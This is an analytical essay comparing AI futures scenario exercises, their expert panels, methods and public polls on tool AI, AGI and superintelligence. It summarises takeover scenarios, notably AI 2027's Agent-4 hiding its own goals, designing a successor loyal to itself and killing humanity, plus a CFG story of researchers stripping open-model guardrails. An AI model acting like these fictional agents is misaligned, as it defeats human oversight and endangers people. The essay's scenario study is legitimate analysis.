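The headcounts are only loosely comparable. GO-Science consulted its 70 experts for two publications, the scenarios and a paper on the future risks of AI. The Millennium Project reports that it submitted 22 questions to 55 experts, but according to its 2023 presentation, it interviewed about 25 of them and "documented" the other 30. According to FFRC, some experts answered in writing, and all of them could choose which questions to address. In the project's second phase, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 gave at least one answer. These 229 gave 2,109 answers in total, or about nine each, to a questionnaire with 41 possible requirements and five models of governance.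 The percentages for single items may therefore be based on far fewer than 229 people.

CFG excluded people with direct industry affiliations to keep commercial interests out, although company researchers may know about systems that nobody outside has seen. The rule applied only to present jobs, so the panel could include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The Foresight Institute, by contrast, included three contributors from Anthropic, DeepMind and Google in its tool AI scenario. They could say what developers find technically realistic, but their employers would lose business if governments limited AI to tools. Neither policy removes bias, but readers can allow for it when a team publishes its contributors' affiliations, as the Foresight Institute did.

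The Ottawa organisers couldn't do that because they used the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule makes it easier for intelligence officials to speak openly about weaknesses in national security. It also means that when Cass-Beggs and da Mota attribute a point to "some participants", readers can't tell whether it came from officials, academics or companies with a commercial interest.

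The panels also overlap. CFG's list of experts includes Cass-Beggs and da Mota, as well as Dexter Docherty and Hamish Hobbs, who helped write the OECD's scenarios. It also includes Kokotajlo, whose 2021 story was one of CFG's models. RAND adapted "Rising Choir" from an entry in a competition run by Existential Hope, the Foresight Institute programme that later produced *AI Pathways*. Such connections are natural in a small field and help good ideas spread. But when several sets of scenarios all contain a race between the United States and China, readers shouldn't count them as fully independent judgements.

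CFG's published list also has only 18 names, including three of CFG's own senior fellows, although CFG refers to 20 experts. CFG thanks Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, for contributing several experts, but nobody on the list has that affiliation, so readers can't tell from it who advised CFG on China.

Almost everyone on these panels is an expert, an official or a business leader. Aguirre, a contributor to the tool AI scenario, accepts that some cures would come later without AGI. No one on the panel represented the patients who would wait. Experts can estimate the length of a delay, but they have no special authority to decide whether the added safety justifies it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly leave estimates of benefits and risks to scientists, and the question of how much risk to accept to political decisions, ideally with citizens involved.

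Wider recruitment only partly helps. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that governance will fail if a small circle of experts and powerful states designs it. The project's local branches recruited diplomats, lawyers, politicians and ethicists, as well as AGI specialists, for the Delphi study. But 76% of the participants who stated their gender were men, and people who take part in a long questionnaire about AGI are unlikely to resemble the public.

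### Separate panels and finished drafts

The Foresight Institute listed different people for its two futures, so no group judged both. Suppose the tool AI contributors had given their future 8 out of 10 and the d/acc contributors had given theirs 6. The gap could mean that tool AI is the better future or that its panel was easier to please. If the same 13 people had rated both, each person's two scores could be compared directly, and a generous rater would have raised both. Separate panels have an advantage for developing each idea as far as possible, because the writers can consult people who have thought about that idea for years.

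The Washington workshop had the same limitation, because only one group worked through each future in detail. The organisers assigned one group to "Rising Choir" and the other to "The Singularis", and each group reported to the full meeting.

Asking people about a finished draft also leads to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever they see first. An expert who receives five scenarios will usually suggest changes to those five, and may never mention a sixth that they would have thought of without the draft. CFG reduced this problem by asking its experts about gaps as well as plausibility, but they still began from CFG's narratives, and the long standoff in "Arms Race" was a new ending for a scenario already in the draft. The Foresight Institute interviewed people as well as asking for comments on written reports. Interviews give contributors a chance to shape a scenario before they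 react to it, but the institute's list doesn't show which contributors were interviewed and which commented on reports.

RAND's participants also received their scenarios from the organisers, because they had no agreed vision of a good future with AI and no time to develop one. The groups spent much of the morning disputing the assumptions. After lunch and three presentations on the history of technology, they turned to wider questions of policy. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, though the groups had also had a morning to raise their objections. The researchers recommend that later workshops formally test whether the history helps, start with scenarios that participants write themselves, and invite a wider range of people.

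GO-Science's original scenarios show how a panel's opinion can limit the futures a report describes. GO-Science reports that most of the experts it consulted agreed that governments would have to intervene to manage the risks of AI and secure its benefits. For this reason, and because its scenarios contain no new policies, it left out any largely benign future, though it says a more positive one is not implausible. It also warns that experts reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and that the set may lack some perspectives.

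### The questions that projects published

RAND's organisers asked which key actions people took between 2025 and 2030, how later events played out, and which surprises helped or hindered the path to the future in the scenario. These questions are about the conditions for that future, so a participant could answer all of them while believing that it would never happen, or hoping that it wouldn't.

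*Transition from Artificial Narrow to Artificial General Intelligence Governance* (Glenn, 2021) lists the Millennium Project's 22 questions for the first phase, and the report on the second phase prints all 12 Delphi questions. Several of the Delphi questions start from the premise that a United Nations agency certifies national licences for AGI, and are about what the agency should require. Participants who thought nobody should build AGI could say so in a comment, but had no such option to rate. In other questions, participants rated how effective a model of governance would be, not whether they wanted it. For example, 45% expected high or very high effectiveness from a model in which AGI emerges through many developers and nobody owns it.

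Other projects published less about their questions. CFG describes the kinds of question it asked, such as whether AI could help someone develop biological weapons, which it put to biosecurity specialists. It does not give the wording. The Foresight Institute's account of *AI Pathways* contains no interview questions. Cass-Beggs and da Mota print the scenarios and summarise the discussion but do not list the facilitators' questions. The full text of GO-Science's 2026 update, *AI 2030 Scenarios*, has annexes on capability, uncertainties and changes, but none contains an interview guide.

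The wording of questions matters because experts can hold views that sound contradictory when an interviewer combines the questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports what foreign policy specialists expect AI and its governance to look like by 2035. An expert might expect fierce competition and still want a treaty. Small changes in wording can also affect the answers. Beatrice Erkers, commenting on the announcement of *AI Pathways*, said that interviewees mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted very differently to a limit "locked in forever".

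### An illustrative protocol

The following interview is an illustration that none of these projects used. The interviewer sends each person definitions beforehand, but no draft, and then asks about all three futures. The definitions have to be explicit because people define the terms differently. The Millennium Project, for instance, defined AGI as a system that can edit its own code, which many other definitions do not require.

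The three futures are set in 2035 and must not overlap. In the tool AI future, people could build AGI but have chosen to use only systems they direct. In the AGI future, AGI is widely used. Superintelligence exists only in the superintelligence future. The interviewer also offers "none of these", which covers a world where research has stalled.

| Question | Possible wording | Use of the answer |
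|---|---|---|
| What do you expect? | "How likely is each future? Please make the four figures add up to 100%." | Shows what the person thinks will happen |
| What do you want? | "Which would you choose, for how long, and what would you give up for it?" | Shows a preference and its price |
| What would have to be true? | "Assume that this future has arrived. What had to happen first?" | Supplies causes and conditions for the scenario |
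| What would change your mind? | "What could you learn in the next two years that would change your forecast? What would change your preference?" | Identifies evidence to look for |

A hypothetical economist gives tool AI a 10% chance, AGI 50%, superintelligence 15% and none of these 25%. She would choose tool AI for 20 years, even if that delayed some medicines. She thinks it would need an agreement between the United States and China and a reliable way to inspect data centres. A successful trial of such inspections would raise her forecast for tool AI, but her preference would change only if researchers learned how to make AGI safe. If the interviewer had asked only what she thought of tool AI, she might have called it the best option without mentioning that she gave it a 10% chance.

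The last two questions need a separate answer for each future, since the conditions for tool AI may be what prevents AGI. The interviewer should also vary the order of the futures, because the one someone discusses first can become the standard for the others. Three futures can come in six orders, so 18 interviews would allow three people per order. The interviewer would show a draft and ask what was wrong with it only after hearing these answers. The team could then send everyone the group's answers without names and invite revisions. It would keep both versions so that readers could see who had changed their forecast and who had changed their preference.

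## How the tool AI, AGI and superintelligence futures are written and compared

After the interviews, the writers have conditions, causes and objections, few of them dated and some contradictory. To make a scenario, they have to put events in order and decide which ones cause others. Some writers work backward from the ending, and others work forward from the present.

### Working backwards from 2035

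John Robinson, a Canadian energy policy researcher, coined the word "backcasting" in 1982. He proposed that analysts describe an energy system people might want, then work out whether a country could get there and by what steps, instead of projecting how much energy it would use. The Foresight Institute was teaching the technique before it published *AI Pathways*. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a Foresight Institute course in San Francisco in February 2025 that helped people design their own scenarios for 2035, when *AI Pathways* also ends.

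The Foresight Institute gives each of its two futures a timeline, a set of enabling conditions, and an account of the tensions and trade-offs. One institution from the tool AI future shows how these parts depend on one another. Petrini and Erkers imagine "capital dividend funds", which are national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories, and pay dividends to citizens. A writer could backcast such a fund as follows. (The steps and dates are an illustration, not Petrini and Erkers' own timeline.)

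- 2035: citizens receive a yearly dividend that makes a difference to a household's budget.
- 2033: the companies in the fund earn enough to pay it.
- 2030: the fund acquires its shares, under a law that defines which companies must hand them over.
- 2029: legislators settle who runs the fund and whether it votes at shareholders' meetings.
- 2027: a party wins an election with the fund in its programme.

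Each line gives something that had to happen before the line above it. The writer then looks for steps that are too large, as those in 2029 and 2030 may be. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reported that two American proposals of this kind had not settled who would sit on the fund's board, whether it would have voting rights, or how the money would reach households. Later the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill that addressed some of these points. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), the government would take 50% of the equity in AI companies and of any shares they issued afterwards. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, which would pay out 5% a year.

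The bill also shows how hard the 2030 step is. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest so that the government took a share only of that business. But according to Axios, the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as well as companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Petrini and Erkers' funds cover a similar range of assets. A scenario writer would have to decide what counts as AI business, and probably allow a few years for companies to dispute the definition in court.

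The writer should also check the sums. If the 5% is a share of the fund's value, paying $1,000 a year to each of 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion and require a fund worth $6.8 trillion. If the fund owned half of each company, the companies would have to be worth $13.6 trillion. The 2035 line therefore holds only if AI has become extremely valuable by then, which is one of the scenario's enabling conditions. The closest American model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which distributes oil revenue to the state's residents. Fortune notes that a national fund holding unprofitable technology companies that have not yet gone public would be very different.

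A government that owns half of the AI companies collects more money when they sell more AI, but in a tool AI world it also has to stop them from building what might be their most profitable product. A scenario could address this conflict by giving the government's fund non-voting shares, or by making the regulator independent of the treasury. Leaving the conflict out makes the story smoother but less useful to anyone thinking of setting up such a fund.

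### Working forwards, and changing the ending

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) wrote "Plateau" in the other direction, starting from the limits that make AI stall and the assumption that businesses take years to adopt AI. The story is told in periods of several months, each of which has to follow from the one before. For example, a trade war makes American data centres more expensive, but companies have already paid for many of them, so by mid-2026 the largest public models still use more than 100 times as much computation as GPT-4. In early 2027 a fictional company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt at a breakthrough with a training run five times larger than that of any public model.

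The two endings depend on how that run turns out. In "A bright winter", the run produces an agent only a little more reliable. AI shares fall sharply, and many start-ups close or turn to consulting. But daily life is fairly good. Open-source models keep prices low, most people have time to adapt, and nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon.

In "Decentralised mayhem" the run succeeds. Four months later a rival, OmniAI, releases a comparable model whose weights anyone can download. OmniAI adds guardrails meant to survive malicious retraining and withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent, but volunteers soon write their own. In December 2027 a research collective gets through the guardrails without making the model worse, and hackers use the uncensored versions against shops, logistics networks and town governments. The US, the EU and China eventually ban the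 open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online.

Branching the story at one event lets readers see exactly what the difference between the endings depends on. The result is odd in "Plateau", because AI stalls in the better ending but only seems to in the worse one, which drops the assumption that gave the scenario its name.

Criticism can also add a branch to a scenario. In response to outside experts' objections, CFG added a long standoff to "Arms Race" as an alternative to war. A ministry expecting war within two years would harden its power grid and stockpile chips, whereas one expecting a standoff would need export controls and crisis hotlines that still worked after several changes of government.

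### The tool AI pathway

Petrini and Erkers define tool AI as AI with limited agency that assists people instead of acting autonomously. Their definition is closer to Karnofsky's original idea than to Aguirre's because it doesn't explicitly limit how much a system knows or how many subjects it covers.

In the Foresight Institute's scenario, developers keep scaling up AI but focus on systems that people direct. The clearest case is science, where researchers would work much as the chemists do in the drug example. The contributors' work fits this emphasis on science. Adam Marblestone's Convergent Research and Ben Reinhardt's Speculative Technologies support research that universities and companies tend to neglect, and Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist.

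"A bright winter" gives a useful picture of services in a tool AI world, even though its people arrived there by accident. Doctors use AI for diagnosis where the law allows and learn to cross-check its recommendations. Scheduling assistants have hard-coded safeguards against double-booking. A tool AI world in 2035 might have much better systems, but these modest examples show the division of labour that tool AI requires.

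The Future of Life Institute describes this pathway as one that gives priority to human oversight and democratic control, which are separate things. A doctor who can overrule a diagnostic system has oversight of it, while democratic control concerns who decides which systems hospitals may use and on what terms. A hospital might supervise its software perfectly and still depend on a foreign company that sets the price and could withdraw the product. Capital dividend funds address one part of democratic control, who receives the profits. They would give citizens a say in what companies build only if the funds voted their shares.

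Even if people still direct the work, a world of tool AI can need such funds because tools can eliminate jobs without AGI. For example, a tool that lets one accountant do the work of five can put the other four out of work. The funds' assets also include robots and automated factories, so Petrini and Erkers evidently expect a good deal of automation.

They don't expect the funds to end poverty. One reader who commented on the launch post thought this too gloomy, arguing that if AI automates office work first, demand for physical work will rise and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots fill nearly all of those jobs too. That is plausible, but in a scenario that already has fleets of robots, this relief may be nearly over by 2035. National funds also do little for people in countries with no AI industry to own.

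Aguirre has since set out how he would keep everyone within the limit. The Future of Life Institute's *Why we should build AI tools, not AI replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* lists legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system itself, and international cooperation.

A writer can avoid this problem by assuming that AGI is out of reach. *AI in 2035* by stdm, another hopeful scenario with the same end date, does this. Its method is to change a few assumptions, let them play out across society for 10 to 15 years, keep the story realistic and "add a pinch of hope". One changed assumption is that there will be no fundamental leap towards AGI. Because nobody in that world has to give anything up or inspect data centres, the scenario is easier to write than a tool AI scenario, but less informative about whether restraint could work.

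### The d/acc pathway

The d/acc scenario is mainly about who runs the technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, coined the term "d/acc" in 2023 and contributed to the scenario. Petrini and Erkers assume that coordination technologies, which help many people decide and act together, drive progress in science, governance and infrastructure. Supporters of d/acc deliberately leave room for many approaches, so the scenario has to describe particular institutions to make the idea concrete.

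In this history's energy sector, for example, communities run microgrids, which are local networks of solar panels and batteries. They stay connected to the main grid, buy electricity when it is cheap, sell it when it is expensive, and earn fees for keeping the grid stable. If the main grid fails, they disconnect at once and supply themselves. Software moves demand between the grid, community batteries and electric cars. The projects that do best sell services to the main grid rather than trying to leave it, and the income pays for their development.

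The same reader objected that batteries are still far too expensive for storing several days' electricity. The scenario's business model doesn't solve this, because trading can pay for a small battery but hardly for a large one. If a household uses 30 kWh a day, a 10 kWh battery can charge and discharge daily and earn something each time, but most of a three-day reserve of 90 kWh would sit idle until a long power cut. Only well-off communities are therefore likely to have both. Petrini and Erkers anticipate this "resilience inequality", in which richer places get through a long grid failure and poorer ones do not.

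Other parts of the scenario drew similar objections. Local container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale farming, but container farms that use artificial light would be inefficient and expensive. Scientists divide their careers among universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and companies, so they depend less on any one institution, but the reader suspected that most would rather specialise.

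D/acc is hard to compare with AGI or superintelligence because its definition doesn't limit AI's capabilities. For example, a community could run its microgrid with a simple program or with an AGI.

### Same capability, different outcomes

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote two scenarios with the same level of AI capability, which helps show what else matters. In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, but only "Augmented Growth" keeps people in the loop and has an economic boom. "Transformation Economy" scores high on security, so AI running out of control is not its main problem. The systems mostly do what their owners want, but many people lose their jobs.

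GO-Science's futures with less capable AI also differ from each other. AI progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but in "Open Frontier" capable models are widely available and many more people use them, so job losses are considerable and the harm is hard to contain with security measures. The world in "Open Frontier" is arguably worse than in "Augmented Growth", even though its AI is weaker.

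"Take-Off" is the only one of the five scenarios in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Growth is substantial, but many people lose their jobs, and misaligned systems (ones whose goals differ from what people intended) pose severe risks. There is no version of "Take-Off" with a good outcome, so readers can't separate the effects of very high capability from those of the race that the scenario also includes.

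CFG's five scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many developers lead it. In "Plateau", progress is gradual and there are many developers. In "Big AI", agents transform whole industries, and leadership depends on computing power. China falls behind because it lacks hardware, and Europe because it is divided. In 2027, crises over deepfakes push the US towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed ones. A few companies gain control of the software people use to run their lives. In one ending, digital workers drive growth while labour and ethics are neglected. In the other, the companies become too powerful for even governments to challenge. The loss of control is political, since people still supervise the agents.

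In the other three scenarios, AI progresses faster or could do so. In "Diplomacy" a major incident frightens governments into cooperating. In "Arms Race" the US and China compete for an advantage that each thinks could be decisive. CFG attributes the speed of "Take-off" to AI systems that improve themselves. Much of the difference between these futures therefore comes from whether they assume that AI can take over AI research and that rival governments trust each other enough to slow down when it does.

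### What the scores and measures record

GO-Science plots each scenario's six scores, from 1 to 5, on a six-pointed chart. The chart for "Augmented Growth" is fairly even, while the one for "Take-Off" is lopsided, with high scores for capability and labour displacement and low ones for security, cooperation and distribution.

A bigger shape does not mean a better world, because a high score is good for security but usually bad for labour displacement. The scores of "Slow Burn" add up to 13. If its displacement score rose from 1 to 5 and its security score fell from 4 to 1, the total would rise to 14, though most people would much rather live in the original version. Averages also mean little because the points have no common unit. The step from 1 to 2 on capability may involve a bigger change than the step from 4 to 5 on adoption. The scores are best used to compare scenarios on one dimension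 at a time.

CFG tracks progress by the computation used to train the largest models, which is an input, and by how far AI has automated AI research, which is closer to an output. Training computation has a natural unit, the number of operations, and developers or regulators can estimate it without knowing what the model can do.

"Plateau" shows why one measure isn't enough. The largest public models of mid-2026 use well over 10²⁷ operations, so FrontierAI's final run uses more than 5 × 10²⁷. The run uses the same amount of computation in both endings but disappoints in one and succeeds in the other, so someone who tracked only computation could not tell the endings apart. Tracking the automation of research would help more, but it is harder to measure, since a company might write most of its code with AI and still be waiting for experiments to finish. CFG's threshold of a threefold speed-up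 applies to the whole research process, including the waiting.

### *AI 2027* as a single storyline

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, which uses one detailed story where CFG uses five. They offered it as their best guess about the future, so it is as much a forecast as a scenario. They drew on trends in AI progress, role-play exercises, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI.

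The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI to speed up its own research. In January 2027 its second-generation agent triples the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, which is close to CFG's threshold. Chinese spies steal the agent soon afterwards. In March the next generation codes better than any human, and by autumn the fourth, Agent-4, is doing most of the research. Its supervisors struggle to follow its work and find evidence that it has goals of its own. The news leaks, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

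If the committee continues, OpenBrain stays ahead of China, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. People hand the AI more and more of the economy and the military, and in 2030 it kills them with biological weapons. If the committee slows down, outside researchers help build a system whose reasoning people can read, and the US pools its companies' computing power and reaches a settlement with China. Most people become rich, but a very small group controls the superintelligence. "AI 2027" describes this ending as hopeful but does not recommend the path to it.

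AI Futures Project has since published a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 until 2040. It is a normative scenario, like the tool AI half of *AI Pathways*, but superintelligence arrives when the delay ends. The writers again worked events out step by step because they distrust abstractions such as doom and utopia.

Detail of this kind can mislead readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, finds the story very effective as fiction, and observes that it is written like a thriller but crafted to look like science, with interactive graphs and many citations. A citation may support the claim that computing power is growing but not the claim about what a committee will do in October 2027, and a reader caught up in the plot can easily miss the difference.

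Still, the detail lets readers disagree precisely. Someone who thinks that China couldn't steal the agent, or that experiments would hold up research however good AI is at coding, can name the month in which the story goes wrong. The bigger drawback is that the two endings share everything up to the committee's decision. If AI doesn't speed up research much, both endings become irrelevant, whereas CFG's readers would still have "Plateau" and "Big AI".

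### The three worlds side by side

Where a named scenario supplies an entry, the table uses it. "Take-Off" here refers to the UK scenario, whose AI only just meets the usual definition of superintelligence.

| | Tool AI world | AGI world | Superintelligence world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tool AI Pathway: advanced tools provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy: AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Take-Off: AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
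| Autonomy | Tool AI Pathway: limited; systems assist people | Augmented Growth: people stay involved in most tasks. Transformation Economy: AI does most tasks without them | *AI 2027*: AI does the research that produces its successors |
| Human control | Tool AI Pathway: human oversight and democratic control | Augmented Growth: common standards keep systems mostly secure. Transformation Economy: security is fairly good, supervision rare | Take-Off: misaligned systems pose severe risks. *AI 2027*, if the committee continues: people lose control entirely |
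| Jobs | Tool AI Pathway: citizens receive dividends, but poverty persists | Augmented Growth: many new roles. Transformation Economy: widespread job losses | Take-Off: widespread job losses and substantial growth |
| Distribution of power | Tool AI Pathway: public funds own part of the AI infrastructure and robots | Transformation Economy: profits go largely abroad | *AI 2027*, if the committee slows down: a small group controls superintelligence |
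| International cooperation | Aguirre's proposal: countries cooperate to keep AI within limits | Augmented Growth: international safety standards. Transformation Economy: weak | Take-Off: a race. *AI 2040*: the US and China agree to delay |

The AGI column contains two quite different societies, mostly because employers, courts and trading partners do different things with the same machines. Whether an AGI world has enough jobs therefore depends on which society is meant. The superintelligence column divides in a similar way over cooperation. But almost every cell in the tool AI column comes from one scenario, so that column looks more settled than the other two only because fewer people have written about it. A second team might well have described a tool AI world in which a handful of companies own all the tools.

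### Different years, policies and moods

The table also describes its worlds at different dates. The tool AI scenario runs to 2035, the UK ones to 2030, and both endings of "Plateau" to 2029. Five years is a long time in this field. In the METR measurements that GO-Science cites, software task length rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. Institutions also take time to produce results. In the illustrative timeline above, the dividend fund acquires its shares in 2030 but pays a worthwhile dividend only in 2035. If the story stopped in 2030, the tool AI world would have a fund and no dividends, and its jobs row would look rather more like that of "Transformation Economy".

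The treatment of policy distorts the comparison further. GO-Science's scenarios contain no new UK policies, whereas Petrini and Erkers build policies into theirs. The dividends in the tool AI column therefore come from a scenario with a policy response, while the job losses in "Transformation Economy" come from one without. Adding the fund to "Transformation Economy" would correct for this, and is possible but awkward because the profits in that scenario go largely abroad. The UK couldn't require foreign companies to hand over half their shares, as the Sanders bill would require of American ones, and would probably have to buy them at the market price. This difficulty comes from the companies' location rather than from AGI. An American government could set up a fund as easily with AGI as with tool AI, and perhaps more easily if AGI companies were worth more.

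The scenarios also have different purposes. GO-Science designed its scenarios to test government policy under difficult conditions, and states that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. The Foresight Institute's programme is called Existential Hope. When a hopeful writer describes tools and a cautious one describes AGI, some of the difference between their worlds comes from the writers' outlooks. The contrast within *AI 2027* is fairer because the same people wrote both a catastrophe and an escape from it, with the same technology in each. A comparable test of tool AI would need at least four stories by one team, ending in the same year: a good and a bad world with tools, and a good and a bad world with AGI. The bad world with tools could be one of concentrated power, which Aguirre himself counts as a real concern. A government that kept every system under perfect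 human control could use all of them to watch its citizens.

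## What the exercises show about which future people prefer

In *AI Pathways*, Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a tool AI future, at least for the near term. In most recent American surveys, a majority wants slower or more tightly controlled AI. Both results are stated preferences, which are what people say they want rather than what they choose when they have to give something up. As far as is known, neither the interviews nor the surveys had people compare tool AI, AGI and superintelligence on equal terms, so the evidence that people prefer tool AI in particular is thin.

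### Tool AI as an interim stage

Erkers said interviewees mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent limit. She made the remark in *Foresight Institute launches two possible future scenarios with AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can). She thought people liked tool AI because it preserves "option value", meaning they could still develop AGI later, ideally after society had absorbed tool AI and set up systems to handle something more powerful.

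Someone can hold this view and still think AGI would be better in the end. Suppose an expert rates a world with safe AGI at 100, a tool AI world at 60 and a disaster at 0. If she thinks AGI built today has an even chance of going well, its expected value is 50, so she prefers tool AI. If she expects 20 years of research to raise that chance to 90%, the expected value of AGI will then be 90, and she will want to lift the limit. She can consistently support tool AI as an interim stage and oppose it as a permanent one.

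Aguirre's proposals are among the strictest, but even he writes of choosing not to replace humanity with machines "at least for a while" in the chapter *Engineering the future* of his essay *Keep The Future Human*.

An interim preference does not specify how long the "near term" lasts or what would end it. One expert might want to wait until developers can show that AGI is safe, and another until governments have reformed taxes and welfare. The two would give the same answer in an interview today but disagree once one condition was met and the other was not. Their answers also assume that a society could maintain the limit for that long, which is a question of feasibility rather than preference.

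### One vote in 39

Erkers was replying to Denkenberger, the forum member who had also questioned the d/acc scenario's batteries and container farms. He found the experts' preference very interesting because his own polls showed little support for banning AI agents.

*Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to place themselves on a 21-point scale. Position 1 was "Accelerate ASI everywhere (subsidy, no regulations)", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Position 7 was neutral, and position 21 was "Never build AGI (Stop AI)". "Ban AI agents", at position 13, received one of the 39 votes. It fell between a ban on "a certain level of autonomous code writing" and a pause if AI caused a major disaster.

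Denkenberger gives the other results as percentages, which correspond to 5 votes for never building AGI, 10 for some form of pause now, 8 for a pause after a particular event or threshold, 12 for other regulation, 2 for neutrality and 2 for accelerating AI in a safer American laboratory.

Each voter could choose only one position, so the vote shows how many people liked a ban on agents best, not how many would accept one. The 15 people who wanted an immediate pause or no AGI at all chose something more drastic than a ban on agents. One voter commented that positions 9 to 15, which include the ban, were all acceptable, though he disliked going above 11 because it began to feel authoritarian. Another realised after voting that he sympathised with several of the conditional pauses further along the scale.

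Denkenberger's other poll is better evidence for his point. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, he posted the same options as separate comments on LessWrong, a forum whose members often discuss the risks of AI, and about 30 people marked whether they agreed with each. Voters could support both a ban on agents and a pause, but the ban still had "near zero support". Denkenberger distinguishes this from the "strong opposition" to never building AGI, so voters may have been split or indifferent about the ban rather than hostile to it. The most popular option was pausing AI now if every country did so.

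On this reading, the two groups' views look closer. The LessWrong voters wanted to hold AI back temporarily but rejected giving up AGI permanently, which is close to what Erkers thinks her interviewees meant. Denkenberger pointed out that his option implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have done better. He has since said he would add an option to pause at AGI, which none of the 21 positions offered.

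The wording also differs because Petrini and Erkers describe a world with many of AGI's benefits and people in charge, while "Ban AI agents" mentions only a prohibition. A person might want that world but prefer to reach it through liability law or licensing rather than a ban. Some tool AI proposals, including Aguirre's, would also allow agents with guaranteed limits.

The respondents also differed, as the Foresight Institute invited its experts while the forum voters chose to take part. Denkenberger warns that his samples could be badly skewed. No group answered both questions, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from the respondents and how much from the wording.

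### What 12 out of 13 would prove

The project did not publish the numbers behind "nearly every expert". The best case for the finding would be that all 13 contributors to the tool AI scenario gave interviews and 12 of them preferred tool AI.

If the institute had drawn these 13 at random from all AI experts, a 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer tool AI would run from about 64% to nearly 100%. The lower limit is 64% because, if that were the true share, a random group of 13 would contain 12 or more supporters about one time in 40. With 11 supporters instead of 12, the interval would run from about 55% to 98%. So a random sample this small could show that most experts favoured tool AI, but not how large the majority was.

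The institute didn't choose the interviewees at random, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for that. Suppose that experts are evenly divided, but that supporters of tool AI are four times as likely as opponents to end up on a panel about it, because the organisers know them or because they are more interested in the subject. Each interviewee then has an 80% chance of being a supporter, and a panel of 13 will have at least 12 supporters nearly a quarter of the time. The actual panel included Aguirre, who had already published his case for tool AI.

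The finding still has some value because the panel also included people from companies trying to build AGI. If they also preferred tools, that would be more surprising than Aguirre's answer, but the published summary doesn't break the preference down by person or employer, so readers can't tell whether they did.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Representative surveys don't depend on who was invited to take part in an exercise, although none of the recent ones offered tool AI as an option. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes closest. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents first read definitions. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that pursue complex goals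 independently and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Should developers build it? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
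| In between ("ambiguous") | 22% | 16% |
| Yes, through normal business or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

Like Erkers' interviewees, more respondents wanted to wait for the technology than to give it up. Of the 57% who objected to building expert-level AI under current conditions, about seven in ten would accept it once it was safe. For superhuman AI, those who would wait and those who would give it up are nearly equal in number. A permanent limit below AGI might therefore appeal to about one American in six. A temporary limit might appeal to a majority if people who want AGI withheld until it is safe also want the tools that would replace it, which Bryson Gillette didn't ask about.

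The sponsor campaigns against superintelligence and released the survey with a public statement calling for a prohibition. The descriptions that respondents read were fairly balanced about benefits and risks, but the one for superhuman AI added that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level systems within months or even weeks. That may have made some people more cautious. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* (its publisher takes donations from the institute) quotes the statement, which is also conditional. It would lift the prohibition once there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

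Campaigners can easily overstate what such figures show. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition on superintelligence* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% who wanted it "as quickly as possible" from 100%. But the other 95% include about 11% who would leave development to normal business processes, which is roughly how the race began, and 16% in the ambiguous group.

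People who scored higher on a test of what AI can already do were more cautious. Among high scorers, 71% objected to building expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of low scorers. But the test asked, among other things, whether AI can deceive people or act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had followed warnings about AI had an advantage. People who worked in AI were much more relaxed, and 52% supported unrestricted development. Yet they supported heavy regulation most often, so at least some must have backed both, which respondents can do when a poll presents incompatible proposals one at a time.

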